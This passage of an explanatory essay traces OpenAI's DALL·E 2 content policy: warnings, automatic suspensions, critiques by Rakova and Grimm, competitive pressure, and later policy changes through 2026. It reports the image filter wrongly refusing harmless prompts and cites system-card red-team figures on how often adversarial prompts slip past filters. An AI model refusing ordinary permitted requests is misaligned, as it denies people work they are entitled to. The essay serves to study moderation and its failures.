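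OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had deactivated, and the 450 can't be read as that count. The preview had been limited to 400 people until then, so if the total was close to the maximum of 450, some users must have had more than one violation.

The figures also leave out every prompt that the filter refused, rightly or wrongly, because a refused prompt produces no image and so doesn't affect the rate. Violations that the monitoring system missed are also left out. The system was often wrong when it flagged an image, since reviewers did not confirm about 70% of the images it flagged.

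The low rate was also a poor predictor of the rate after July, because many of the preview users were OpenAI's staff and friends, who had more reason than strangers to follow the policy.

### Warnings, suspensions and lost accounts

When the filter refused a prompt, the user got a warning. Grimm got one in late July on his first attempt, for "The crucified pope, painting by Francis Bacon". It told him that the request might not follow the content policy but did not identify the rule, and it added: "Further policy violations may lead to an automatic suspension of your account." On 19 September OpenAI removed the threat from the message and put a cartoon below it. It is unclear whether OpenAI also relaxed the suspensions.

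OpenAI did not publish the number of warnings that led to a suspension. Grimm concluded from Reddit posts that a user who received tens of warnings, at about one a minute, would almost certainly lose their account. This would affect both people deliberately testing the filter and people rephrasing an innocent prompt to find out what triggered the warnings.

According to OpenAI's help-centre article *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, suspensions were automatic, but staff reviewed them by hand and restored access "right away" if a suspension was unjustified. OpenAI gave no time limit for the review, and a user in AlexTully's thread who had appealed asked how long reactivation usually took. The apparent OpenAI employee in that thread told users who had wrongly lost their accounts to contact support, which suggests that the routine review did not catch every mistake.

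People seem to have reviewed prompts and pictures at different stages. Software could suspend a user over refused prompts before anyone had looked at them. In the cases counted in the May figures, reviewers confirmed that a flagged picture broke the policy before the user lost the account. Automatic suspension made some sense because it could quickly stop a burst of attempts, but a user suspended through a filter error stayed suspended until somebody checked.

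The July terms gave OpenAI more freedom than the help article suggested. It could delete prompts and uploads, or suspend or ban an account, "for any violations", with no minimum number. Users who violated the terms could also lose their rights to existing pictures. Grimm found that each account was tied to an email address, a credit card and a phone number, and that OpenAI rejected virtual numbers, so banned users could not easily start again.

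## Outside criticism and what became of the rules

Bogdana Rakova, the Mozilla fellow, tried DALL·E 2 during the preview through a friend with access, the artist Danielle Baskin, who was taking requests. She first asked for DALL·E 2 painting its self-portrait and got a picture. When she tried "OpenAI's DALL-E 2 feelings for environmental degradation", she got a message that the request might not follow the content policy and that she should try another.

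Rakova read the eleven categories but couldn't tell which one she had violated. She thought a view on the environment might count as "political", or as "deception" if the system associated it with conspiracy theories. She also wondered whether the word "degradation" had triggered the "violence" or "harassment" category. This last guess seems the most likely, since the word can mean humiliation, which the "violence" entry covered. She never found out. She could only write to a general support address, which she compared to a black hole.

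Rakova proposed that companies make it clearer what users may do with a model and set up reporting channels between users and the people who build it. She also wanted companies to work with civil society groups that have relevant expertise, and to pay particular attention to crisis zones and contested topics. These proposals are broad. They leave out details that someone contesting a refusal would need, including who decides the case, a question Rakova herself raised, and the deadline for a decision.

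The best argument against detailed explanations is that they also help people trying to get forbidden pictures, while a wrong refusal usually does a user very little harm. Rakova agreed that hers had done none. But OpenAI could have named a category without publishing its list of blocked words. For example, if the refusal had mentioned violence, Rakova would have known that the filter had misclassified her request.

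OpenAI has since partly addressed this criticism. In its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, the company tells users that they can appeal if they think it has made a mistake in enforcing its policies. It doesn't say there whether they can appeal a single refused prompt.

### Whether the rules could hold with a million users

When the beta opened in July 2022, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that with a million new users, it was only a matter of time before deeply troubling examples appeared. In the report, carried by Michigan Public, he warned of "disinformation on steroids" and said, "People are going to find ways around the rules."

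OpenAI responded by letting people in gradually while it learned, and by closing the accounts of those who abused the tool. This let the company find problems while few people could exploit them, and change rules before most users arrived, as it did in June when it widened the block on public figures.

Farid was almost certainly right that some abuse would get through. By late September, users were making two million pictures a day. At the violation rate implied by OpenAI's May figures, reviewers would have confirmed up to 300 violations a day if users had downloaded or shared every picture, or up to 30 if they had downloaded or shared one in ten. Many of those might have been trivial, but a few serious ones would have been enough to prove Farid right. His warning about disinformation is harder to assess, since a fake picture must also reach people and convince them.

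Later tests give some idea of how much a prompt filter misses. For its *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 results broke the rules. The check on prompts caught 77.2% of these. Adding a check at the image stage raised the total to 96.1%, leaving 27 undetected. DALL·E 2 apparently had no check on finished pictures before users saw them. These rates don't apply directly to DALL·E 2, because the two systems are very different and ordinary users rarely write such prompts, but the results suggest that OpenAI relied heavily in 2022 on the weaker of the two checks.

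### Whether a careful release encouraged careless rivals

OpenAI conceded in its risk document that, even if the DALL·E 2 preview did no direct harm, it "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Vox asked whether it was good for other companies to speed up this work when nobody knew how to fix known problems such as bias. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, told Vox that the field didn't even have standard ways to measure bias.

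Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that real use reveals problems nobody predicts. Vox accepted this but doubted that it justified a launch when so many problems were already known. Vox did credit OpenAI with being more careful than it had been with GPT-3, an earlier text generator that it released to some commercial developers while scholars were still examining it for bias.

OpenAI could also have argued that holding back would achieve little because rivals were already close. Brundage said some of its researchers believed this. But every company in a race can make the same argument about the others, so Vox looked to measures that would change the incentives for all of them. It took two, regulation and public computing resources for academics, from a paper by the AI company Anthropic.

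In August 2022, a few months after DALL·E 2 appeared, Stability AI released an image generator called Stable Diffusion, along with its code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with a recent graphics card and basic programming skills could run it without going through a company's filters. The timing fits the warning about such a rival in OpenAI's risk document, but it doesn't show that DALL·E 2 prompted the release.

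### Whether competition loosened the rules

After Stable Diffusion came out, OpenAI let users upload faces again in September and gave them ownership of their pictures in November. The Guardian linked the September change to competition, while OpenAI cited better filters and requests from users.

OpenAI had already loosened two important rules before Stable Diffusion became public in August. It let users share realistic faces in June and sell their pictures in July. In its July policy, OpenAI also wrote that it was "currently" prohibiting uploads of realistic faces, which presented that ban as temporary. The timing still suggests that competition may have affected when the ban ended. But in September OpenAI kept the eleven categories and its rule against pictures of public figures, which it would have had good reason to loosen first if it were trying to match a rival with no filters.

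The case is stronger for November, because OpenAI's stated reason did not cover older pictures. Grimm suggests, in an admittedly speculative account, that Stable Diffusion put OpenAI under pressure. He points to Microsoft's $10 billion investment two months later as a sign of how much was at stake.

The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a company has more reason to grant its users' requests when they can go elsewhere. Competition probably played some part, but only internal documents or an account from someone involved in the decisions could show how much. Brundage's remark about rivals comes closest to such an account, but it was about releasing DALL·E 2, months before these changes.

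### Grimm's "stochastic penal colony"

Grimm's February 2026 paper was the most sustained attack on the policy. He uses auto-ethnography, the systematic analysis of a researcher's own experience, to describe three encounters with content moderation. Twitter locked his account in October 2021 after he tweeted that he looked forward to oil executives facing capital punishment for genocide. DALL·E 2 refused his first prompt in July 2022, and Pinterest removed five pictures from his collection in March 2024. He draws on the companies' policies, warnings and emails, and on other users' reports.

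Grimm judges this material by standards adapted from Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice, which concerns whether a decision process treats people fairly. He asks whether the companies gave users a hearing ("voice"), left them free to make and act on their own decisions ("agency"), respected their dignity, and were neutral and trustworthy. Grimm added agency to Tyler's standards. Tyler was writing about courts and police, where Grimm thinks people have little agency anyway.

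The title refers to France's former penal colonies and to Kafka's story about a machine that carves into a prisoner's body the law he broke. Grimm sees account suspension as a modern form of banishment that happens out of sight and that software can impose by mistake. He uses "stochastic penal colony" to mean the effect on people of algorithms that operate outside the state's justice system and routinely violate his five standards.

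He counts nine injustices in OpenAI's treatment of DALL·E 2 users. Two concern the content policy, which he says took decisions away from users and left them unsure what it allowed. Most of the others concern the vague warning and the suspensions. OpenAI threatened to suspend him over a request that only "may" have broken the policy, and it let software act as "judge, jury, and executioner". The last two are the clause that took away rights to existing pictures and the request that users report one another, which he compares to autocracies recruiting informants.

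Grimm also argues that political and health pictures are mostly harmless and that banning them works against the public interest in a democracy. He infers that OpenAI wanted to prevent harm to its own reputation.

His criticism of the warning is his most convincing, because his other cases show that a company could explain its decisions better. Twitter told him within seconds which rule his tweet had broken, and its policy gave reasons, examples and exceptions. He still found Twitter's enforcement demeaning, but it shows that OpenAI could have given specific reasons even with automated enforcement.

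The refusal he received is a weaker example than he suggests. He calls "The crucified pope, painting by Francis Bacon" an "entirely reasonable" prompt. It may be, but OpenAI's policy banned images of violent acts and the suffering of others, and a crucifixion involves both. The filter seems to have applied the rule correctly. His example does show that the rule was too broad, since it would exclude a large part of European religious painting.

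The count of nine also overstates the case, because several of the injustices are objections to the same threat of suspension. That threat may have lasted only a few months, since Rakova quoted no such threat during the preview and OpenAI removed it in September. The objection to reporting is the weakest, because someone whose classmates are sharing a humiliating picture of them needs a way to complain.

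Grimm acknowledges that his method lacks even the limited certainty of statistics. One user's experience can show what a warning said, but not how often it was wrong or how most people felt about it. The comparison with a penal colony is also strained, because people could do without the service, and Grimm had already made striking pictures from the same prompt with another image generator. Either concern for its reputation or caution about medical misinformation would explain OpenAI's ban on pictures of patients, and the policy gave no reasons that would help decide between them.

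### When the DALL·E 2 policy ended

On 15 February 2023, OpenAI combined its "use case and content policies" into a single set of usage policies, according to its changelog. The entry doesn't mention DALL·E, so it is unclear whether this replaced the DALL·E 2 policy at once. Earlier entries mostly concern apps that developers built on OpenAI's models, such as tools for writing tweets, and OpenAI had added content guidelines to that document in 2021. The merger may have covered only those guidelines.

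OpenAI's usage policies applied to images by July 2025 at the latest. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (OpenAI, 2025) told users of ChatGPT and the video generator Sora that they had agreed to these policies.

### The G-rated standard

The usage policies of November 2026 contain no G-rated standard and no general ban on nudity. They prohibit sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, any sexualisation of children, and showing graphic sexual or violent material to minors. Asking for "a reclining nude in the style of Titian" no longer breaks a published rule. The health category is also gone, so a watercolour of a nurse vaccinating a child is now allowed.

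The software may still refuse the nude. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, the company again tested its system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. These are some of the results for the model it calls Sunburst:

| Type of prompt | Acceptable picture produced | Forbidden picture blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
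| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Other, including fabricated or compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All types tested | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

OpenAI's system blocked sexual prompts far more often than the others, which shows that OpenAI still filters sexual images heavily. The card doesn't describe those prompts, which may have involved real people or minors, so it's unclear from this result how the system would treat the Titian nude.

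For a while, the rules for Sora's public feed kept a milder version of the 2022 G-rated rule. In 2025, OpenAI said it would remove realistic graphic violence, sexual acts and extremely offensive language from the feed so that it suited "broad audiences". The 2022 rule had also covered pictures that users never shared.

### Politics

OpenAI no longer bans pictures of politicians, ballot boxes or protests as such. Its usage policies prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies even to people with no connection to a campaign, and it covers images as well as text. Campaigns may still use OpenAI's tools for internal memos,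 research or help with a speech that a person will deliver.

Under the later rule, a picture of suffragettes marching through London, which the 2022 policy forbade, is acceptable unless someone uses it in mass campaigning. The later rule fits the harm OpenAI had in mind much better but is harder to enforce, because software can't determine from one poster whether the user is making a thousand of them. OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled".

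Before the US midterm elections, OpenAI changed how it handles some requests for election images. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for images that depict election interference, or that may discourage voting, now produce cartoonish illustrations instead of realistic ones. A user can get a satirical drawing of a stolen ballot box but should not get a fake photograph of one. OpenAI's 2022 policy banned both. Cartoons can also discourage people from voting, and OpenAI says that its ban on doing so still applies to them.

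### Public figures

OpenAI kept its block on public figures for DALL·E 3, which it released in 2023. In a post about the 2024 elections, OpenAI wrote that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates.

That changed on 25 March 2025, when OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator as capable of photorealistic output. In a passage that Willison highlighted in *Introducing 4o image generation*, OpenAI said it was not blocking pictures of adult public figures. Those who objected could opt out through a form.

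Joanne Jang, who had defended OpenAI's caution to NPR in 2022, explained the new approach in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She argued that broad restrictions feel safest, but that companies rarely count the jokes, ideas and useful pictures those restrictions prevent. OpenAI also did not want to decide who was important enough to count as a public figure, a question users had raised in 2022 and its policy had left open.

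The opt-out list avoids that question but shifts the work to the people depicted, who have to know that the list exists. It also does little for people who have died. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora, but only after users had made disrespectful videos of him and his estate had complained (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos*, 2025). The company said that famous people and their relatives should have the final say over how others use their likeness.

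Competition came up again as a possible motive. The Decoder noted that rivals such as xAI restricted images less and might have been putting pressure on OpenAI. Jang's post doesn't mention rivals, and the evidence that competition was a motive is no better than it was for 2022.

### Consent

The 2022 policy barred users from uploading pictures of people without their consent. In its July 2025 guidance, OpenAI applied the rule to editing and required "explicit" consent. The usage policies OpenAI published that October, and those now in force, are narrower. They prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", whether or not the person is famous.

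Suppose a user adds a party hat to a photograph of a colleague without asking her. Uploading the photograph would have broken the 2022 rule, and editing it would have broken the 2025 guidance. The likeness rule in the current usage policies prohibits the edit only if someone might mistake the result for a real photograph. An obvious cartoon of the colleague would not break that rule, though it might break the separate ban on harassment. It is unclear whether OpenAI still enforces the stricter 2025 guidance alongside the usage policies.

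The current wording also helps to reconcile the consent rule with the opt-out list. It requires permission for a fake photograph of a president taking a bribe, but not for a caricature of him. OpenAI still can't tell from an upload whether anyone has consented, but its Images 2.5 system checks the uploaded picture and the prompt together for signs of a malicious edit. That should let it treat a request for a new hairstyle differently from a request to undress someone. The upload filter of summer 2022 blocked realistic faces regardless of the requested edit.

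### The retirement of DALL·E 2

OpenAI told developers on 14 November 2025 that it would retire DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and it shut off API access to both on 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. DALL·E 2 had lasted just over four years. A version of DALL·E inside ChatGPT remained available for a few more months. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* warned users to download their pictures before OpenAI retired that version too. OpenAI recommends GPT-Image-2.6, which it released on 4 November 2026, to developers whose image models it is now retiring.
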